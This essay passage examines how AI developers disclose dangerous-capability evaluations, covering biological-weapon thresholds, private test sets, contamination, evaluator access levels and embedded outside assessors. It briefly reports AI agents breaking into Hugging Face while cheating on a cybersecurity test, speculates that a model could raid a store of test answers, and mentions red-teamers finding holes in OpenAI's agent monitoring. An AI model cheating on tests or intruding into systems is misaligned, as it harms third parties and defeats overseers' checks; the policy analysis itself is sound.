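Companies also leave out results for reasons other than hazard. Meta withheld early results on whether its model resists correction or seeks power because it thought the research too immature to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) omits results outside biology on the grounds that the model's other abilities are comparable to those of GPT-5.5, from which OpenAI developed it. That is reasonable as long as readers can find the GPT-5.5 report. OpenAI restricts GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for biology and drug discovery,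 to approved organisations, so it has limited access to the model itself as well as to some of the information about it.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, concerns help with known weapons, and the higher one, CB-2, help with new ones. Meta also has thresholds called CB1 and CB2, but it defines them differently, so the labels can't be used to compare the two companies. Meta's CB1 covers medium-impact weapons in the hands of people with low or moderate skill, and its CB2 covers high-impact biological weapons in the hands of highly skilled people.

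Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) concludes that the model did not exceed the abilities of the company's most capable model. As with Meta's conclusion, how reassuring this is depends on how dangerous the other model is.

In June, Anthropic treated a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. STREAM calls for companies to disclose this sort of uncertainty. Governments can learn from the disclosure that the margin below CB-2 is getting small. Well-resourced attackers can learn that the model would be worth stealing, though they had probably guessed as much from its general performance.

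Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Readers have to check which form each result refers to. A test of Fable 5.1 shows what an ordinary customer can get from the model, but the safeguards may hide capabilities that a test of Mythos 5.1 could show.

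MCNAIR published an outside review of Anthropic's chemical and biological assessment of Mythos 5.1. According to the review, Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give significant help with known weapons to people with basic technical backgrounds, so it now focuses on testing whether the model could replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. The newest automated test the reviewers knew of for this higher threshold first appeared in the May report.

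Using the same test for several models makes progress easier to see. But if the models come close to full marks, the test can no longer show that they are below the threshold, and the company must rely more on experts' opinions, which are harder for outsiders to check than a score.

Anthropic has promised to publish key information about its tests, "not including sensitive details". The Claude Opus 4 report, for example, describes a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gives no sample question. Reed and colleagues point out that readers couldn't tell whether the questions required simple facts or detailed planning, which greatly affects what a high score means.

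### Why keep the test questions private?

Developers have two reasons to keep test questions private. One is hazard, since a good question about making a weapon may reveal which step is difficult, and the marking guide may explain how to do it. The other is contamination. Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, and if that text includes the questions and answers, a model may repeat them.

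Suppose a model would score 40% on a 100-question test if all the questions were new to it, but its training data included 30 of them with their answers. It gets those 30 right and 40% of the other 70, which is 28, so it scores 58%. If experts score 50%, the model appears to be better than them when it is worse.

On most benchmarks, this kind of error makes a developer's model look better than it is. On a test of dangerous capabilities, it makes the model look more dangerous than it is, so the developer may needlessly restrict a useful product. Publication could also cause the opposite error. If a developer trained its model to refuse the published questions, the model would look safe on the test but might still answer similar questions.

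Contamination and hazard justify different lengths of secrecy. Once testers stop using a set of questions, contamination no longer matters and they could publish the harmless ones, but a hazardous question may stay hazardous for many years. The Virology Capabilities Test leaves out overtly hazardous material, so contamination is probably a larger part of the reason for keeping it private. Hazard is a greater concern with Meta's proxy tests, although replacing the agents should have reduced the hazard.

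Test writers can sometimes avoid the problem by asking about knowledge that is close to the dangerous kind. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark does this with 1,273 biology questions and 408 chemistry questions, all public, so anybody can examine them and run the test. But the questions are multiple-choice and cover general concepts, so a high score is weaker evidence that a model could help somebody with practical work.

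A serious drawback of keeping test questions secret is that outsiders can't find mistakes in them. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that scores on some public biology benchmarks stopped rising well below 100%, which suggests that some of the official answers are wrong. Researchers could investigate this because the questions were public. In a private test of 33 questions, three wrong answers in the marking guide would lower the score of a model that answered everything correctly by about nine percentage points, and people outside the company might never find out.

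Outsiders also can't tell whether a company chose questions that its model was likely to fail. McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars. There is no evidence that an AI company has done anything like this with a chemical or biological test, but such manipulation would be hard to detect when the questions are private.

Publishing a single question would help, and it carries little risk of contamination because a model that had seen one question in a 200-question test could gain at most half a percentage point. The company should say whether the example is typical, as STREAM requires for full credit, because it might otherwise choose the most impressive one.

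It also helps if an outside organisation writes and holds the questions. SecureBio can run the same private test on several companies' models, so a company can't quietly change the questions to suit its own model. Readers still have to trust SecureBio's marking, and SecureBio depends on the companies for early access. SecureBio had the two versions of GPT-5.5 for eight days and did not systematically test whether a determined user could get past the safeguards.

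## Do the arguments for restricted sharing hold for AI evaluations?

A restricted data bank would let approved readers check and compare countermeasure studies without revealing to attackers where the defences fail. This kind of checking works at least as well for AI evaluations, and it has already exposed one weak argument.

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument using material that Anthropic had not published, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. The conclusion may still be right, but readers of the report alone would have struggled to judge it because, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the argument relied substantially on internal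 tests, monitoring and a staff survey, which the report only summarised. A chapter on chemical or biological weapons could have the same fault, and a reviewer with access to unpublished material could find it.

A test on a model is also easier to repeat than an antidote study. An evaluator can rerun a set of questions in days, as long as the developer keeps the tested version available. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that independent replication depends on that version staying available.

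Comparing results is harder because evaluators may have different access to the models they test. Suppose one evaluator can only ask a model questions and reports a score of 40%, while another can give a second model extra training before testing it and reports 60%. The second model may be no more capable than the first. Standard forms would help, as they would for antidotes, but they would have to record each evaluator's level of access. AEF-1, a standard that METR (2025) lists alongside STREAM, covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations.

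Charnock and colleagues propose three levels for describing access.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 ("black-box") | Question it and read its answers, including versions without safeguards | Which hazardous topics were in the training data, and how well the safety filters perform | At least 20 working days |
| AL2 ("grey-box") | Also train it further, and see how likely it was to choose each word | Also how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 working days |
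| AL3 ("white-box") | Also inspect and change its internal workings | Also full test reports and transcripts, and the filters' exact settings | More than 20 working days |

With more access, an evaluator is less likely to miss a dangerous ability but has more information to leak. Full transcripts might contain information about particular pathogens, and even the word probabilities available at AL2 could help a rival work out the model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues think companies could safely offer AL2 now. When they wrote, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model.

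The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. SecureBio had only eight days with GPT-5.5.

### What does each kind of disclosure give away?

Whether a report exposes a gap in the defences depends on how much detail it includes. The table applies Shevlane and Dafoe's factors to three things a developer might publish. A hosted model is one that runs only on the developer's computers.

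| | Bare score | Full set of tasks and answers | Description of a failed safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could attackers get it anyway? | Usually, by trying the model | Only in part, because experts chose which steps matter | Perhaps, by persisting |
| Could they use it? | Only to choose a model | Yes, if the answers contain practical methods | At once if it gives the method, but hardly at all if it gives only the kind of failure |
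| What would defenders learn? | That the model may need stronger safeguards | Whether the test is sound | What to repair |
| Could a remedy reach everyone who needs it? | Yes, on a hosted model | No, because nobody can withdraw a published method | Yes on a hosted model, but not on an open-weight one |

A score on its own therefore has little in common with the line about agents D and E. Governments and customers can also use the score to see how much depends on the safeguards.

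Publishing a full set of hazardous tasks would be much worse. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that some knowledge useful for attack is nearly useless for defence. Their example is a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge, which doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Similarly, a marking guide that explains a step in making a weapon wouldn't help a hospital treat the victims. Publication would mainly help people who want to check the test, and a few approved experts could do that.

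When an evaluation finds that a safeguard has failed, the wording of the disclosure matters most. In October 2026, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks stress-testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. The public learns from this announcement that the monitoring was weaker than OpenAI had known, but an attacker can do very little with it.

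It is unclear whether published scores have ever guided an attacker. Charnock and colleagues warn that leaked details could help attackers, but they don't describe anyone who chose a model or a method because of a published result. Such a case would be hard to detect, since a person who picks a model for its high score looks like any other customer. The argument for hiding scores therefore rests on what attackers might do. There is slightly more evidence for withholding methods, if the account of al-Qaeda copying from journals is right.

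Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded in 2020 that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. That conclusion should not be extended to evaluations, because their paper was mainly about research that helps people build or use AI systems. Their examples were fake news and imitated voices, where the remedy is for millions of people to become more suspicious, whereas a developer that learns from an evaluation that its filter is weak can simply improve it.

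### Where does the comparison with antidotes break down?

An attacker may never learn the line about D and E if a laboratory withholds it, but a model is just as capable after its developer withholds a score, and anyone with an account can still query it. The hazard lies mainly in the model, so controlling who can use it will usually prevent more misuse than controlling who can read about it.

Withholding a model can fail too. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the release of the largest version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake articles and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show how easily a malicious person could do the same.

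An evaluation report is more hazardous when the model is not on sale, because a thief who can't try the model can learn from the report what it does. But a disclosure that might tempt thieves can also warn governments, as with Claude Mythos 5.

A short delay before publication makes sense, as it did with DNA screening, because a developer can usually repair a hosted model for all its users at once. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include a similar delay, which gives time to fix findings before anyone publishes them.

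Delaying disclosure helps much less with open-weight models. Shevlane and Dafoe mention a researcher who in 2003 published a weakness in master-key systems that could be fully fixed only by replacing the system. Building owners at least had a reason to do that. With an open-weight model, the attacker would have to install the repaired version, and can keep the old one even if every other user switches. Testing a model before release is therefore far more useful than issuing a warning afterwards.

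Developers also have more to gain from secrecy than most antidote laboratories. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic says it does not publish everything about its safety work because some of it could help malicious people and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Both reasons are legitimate, but they justify different restrictions. Trade secrets need to be kept from rivals, and hazardous methods from everyone. Embarrassing results need no protection, but a reader who sees a redaction cannot tell which of the three it hides.

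An outside reader can sometimes judge whether a developer was right to withhold information. Anthropic let METR see the unredacted version of its report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) assessed the redactions against four criteria, including their scope. METR made no such assessment in its review of the automated research chapter, where it left open whether Anthropic had been right to leave out the unpublished evidence. Any outside review should routinely include this assessment, since it can be done without making the developer's secrets public.

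Finally, test results on AI models go out of date quickly, whereas the finding that a treatment fails against D may stay useful for years. METR published its reviews of two chapters of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 20 October and 5 November, by which time Anthropic had issued a system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. If governments filed AI results once a year, as they do the treaty forms on biological weapons, most entries would describe models that developers had replaced.

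An attacker gains little from knowing which model was best last year, which weakens the case for keeping scores secret for long. This reasoning doesn't apply to hazardous tasks, which stay hazardous, or to open-weight models, which people can still download and improve years later.

### Who already sees the unpublished details?

No central bank of AI evaluations exists, but several arrangements do part of the job.

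| Arrangement | Who can read the material | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The EU AI Office receives safety frameworks | The AI Office, with outside evaluators testing the models |
| California's SB 53 | Anyone can read the frameworks | The state, which can fine a developer for breaking its own framework |
| Government institutes | British and American testers, by agreement with a company | The institutes' own staff |
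| Anthropic's evaluators | SecureBio, METR and others, with different access | The evaluators, though SecureBio needs approval to publish |
| OpenAI's assessors | Four organisations, on different terms | The assessors, within an agreed scope |

The two legal arrangements largely cover companies' commitments rather than their test results. Both rely on safety frameworks, which are companies' policies for identifying and limiting serious risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that companies can show compliance with the EU's AI law by signing the code, which requires them to supply a framework to the AI Office. SB 53, a California law, requires large developers to publish their frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation.

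Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider", which make it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation under SB 53. The law's fine may even encourage vagueness, because a company is less likely to violate a framework that commits it to very little.

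Charnock and colleagues read the code of practice as requiring companies to give outside evaluators versions of the model with the fewest safeguards, information about its training data, and the results of past tests, where relevant to the risk. However, the code calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

Government institutes have had the closest look at safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, details such as the design of their safety systems and known vulnerabilities, to help them find further weaknesses. The testers who received this hazardous information could also get the vulnerabilities fixed. But the companies share it voluntarily. When the American institute, under its earlier name, chose Scale AI as an outside evaluator in 2025, the company's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US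 AISI* explained that developers could share their results with a network of government institutes "if desired". The OPCW has struggled to collect even compulsory declarations, which suggests that many developers would not share their results.

Rival developers may have better reasons to share with each other. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) compares them to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety information. It suggests that developers could gain by sharing carefully defined risk thresholds and some risk evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that helped fund the trial with beginners, would be an obvious place to share them. But if developers shared this information only with each other, the public would still have to rely on the companies' own account of the risks.

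### The evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies and publish their findings independently. By 5 October both were seeking strict control over what the evaluators could publish, according to people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

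Ten days later Anthropic announced terms that met much of the original pledge. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, although customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remained off limits. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* explains that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly dispute them without revealing the redacted content.

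SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, where evaluators investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Evaluators on the middle tier can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. A right to redact hazardous details would protect the public just as well as a right to block the whole review, so the hazard of the subject doesn't explain why SecureBio has weaker rights. Anthropic has said it treats new partnerships more cautiously and will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after this review.

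On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as embedded assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their assignments, which mostly concern whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI would notice if they didn't. None of the assignments it describes tests whether models can help with chemical or biological weapons.

Critics say the access is too narrow. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and selects the employees Apollo may talk to. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read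 the company's internal messages. She values interviews because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed, which Charnock and colleagues' three levels don't cover. OpenAI responded that there are no standards yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the programme falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

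Even an evaluator with good access has reasons to soften its criticism. METR depends on the companies to let it in, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that the need for good relations with them affected how METR designed the exercise and how readily it objected to redactions. METR and Redwood made a similar admission about their report on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. They worried that a harsher report might deter developers from inviting evaluators in after the next serious incident.

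Money can create the same pressure. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture for its evaluation work, and that the two companies already have a joint business group. In an open letter, evaluators argue against such ties.

These arrangements fall short of a data bank because they don't let approved readers compare several companies' unpublished results. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI and could in principle compare their results, but it has to keep their confidential information separate. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even within the organisation. Reuters reports that the talks also covered banning embedded evaluators from working at more than one company at a time. That would protect trade secrets, but it would remove the people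 best placed to notice that one company's test was much easier than another's.

A true bank would also need unusually good security. Song and colleagues want testers to secure their materials so that developers can't tailor models to them. The models may also be a threat. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and a store of private questions and answers would be an obvious target for a model trying to pass.

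### Three positions on publication

People who want full publication can argue that every other policy lets developers choose their critics. Anthropic and OpenAI decide who reviews them and how much those reviewers see. Anyone can examine a published result, including people no company would invite. Reed and colleagues did not need permission to add the human comparison missing from Google DeepMind's report. Publication also does little extra harm when the model is already on sale. When a test would be hazardous to publish, testers can often design a harmless substitute, as Hong and colleagues did for their laboratory trial, and publish that in full.

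Relying on harmless substitute tasks is also the weak point of this position. A model may do better or worse on them than on the dangerous tasks, and only a test closer to the real danger can show which.

For that kind of test, the alternative is to publish a summary and show the details only to approved parties. Supporters can point out that far fewer people need these details than needed the H5N1 mutations, since a handful of experts can check a test of a hosted model and the developer can then fix the problem. The public can still learn what kind of information was withheld. After METR evaluated GPT-5, its researcher Sato listed the redactions, which included longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances. Sato said that none of the redactions had affected the conclusions. Readers have to trust METR about this, though without METR they would have to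 trust OpenAI.

The strength of this position depends on who the approved parties are. If the developer selects them, pays them and can end their access, they may be nearly as reluctant to criticise it as its own staff. A government institute or a separately funded evaluator with a right to publish would be a stronger check. Anthropic's terms with METR show that a company can accept much of this and still protect hazardous details.

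The case for withholding is strongest when a result would itself guide misuse and nobody can repair the weakness. Suppose testers find that an open-weight model, after a little extra training, correctly explains a difficult step in making a weapon. The transcript would be useful to an attacker for as long as copies of the model exist. The public couldn't do anything with it, and each approved reader could leak it. The testers could tell the government that the model had crossed a threshold and lock the transcript away.

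But the supposedly untreatable botulinum toxin shows what can go wrong when too few people can examine an alarming result. The explanation in the transcript might be mistaken, and at least one independent expert should check it before anyone acts on it. The developer should also disclose that it is withholding something, because otherwise outsiders can't tell whether it is protecting them or its sales. If the model is still unreleased, the result is a strong reason not to release the weights, since doing so would give everyone access to the hazard while the warning stayed secret.
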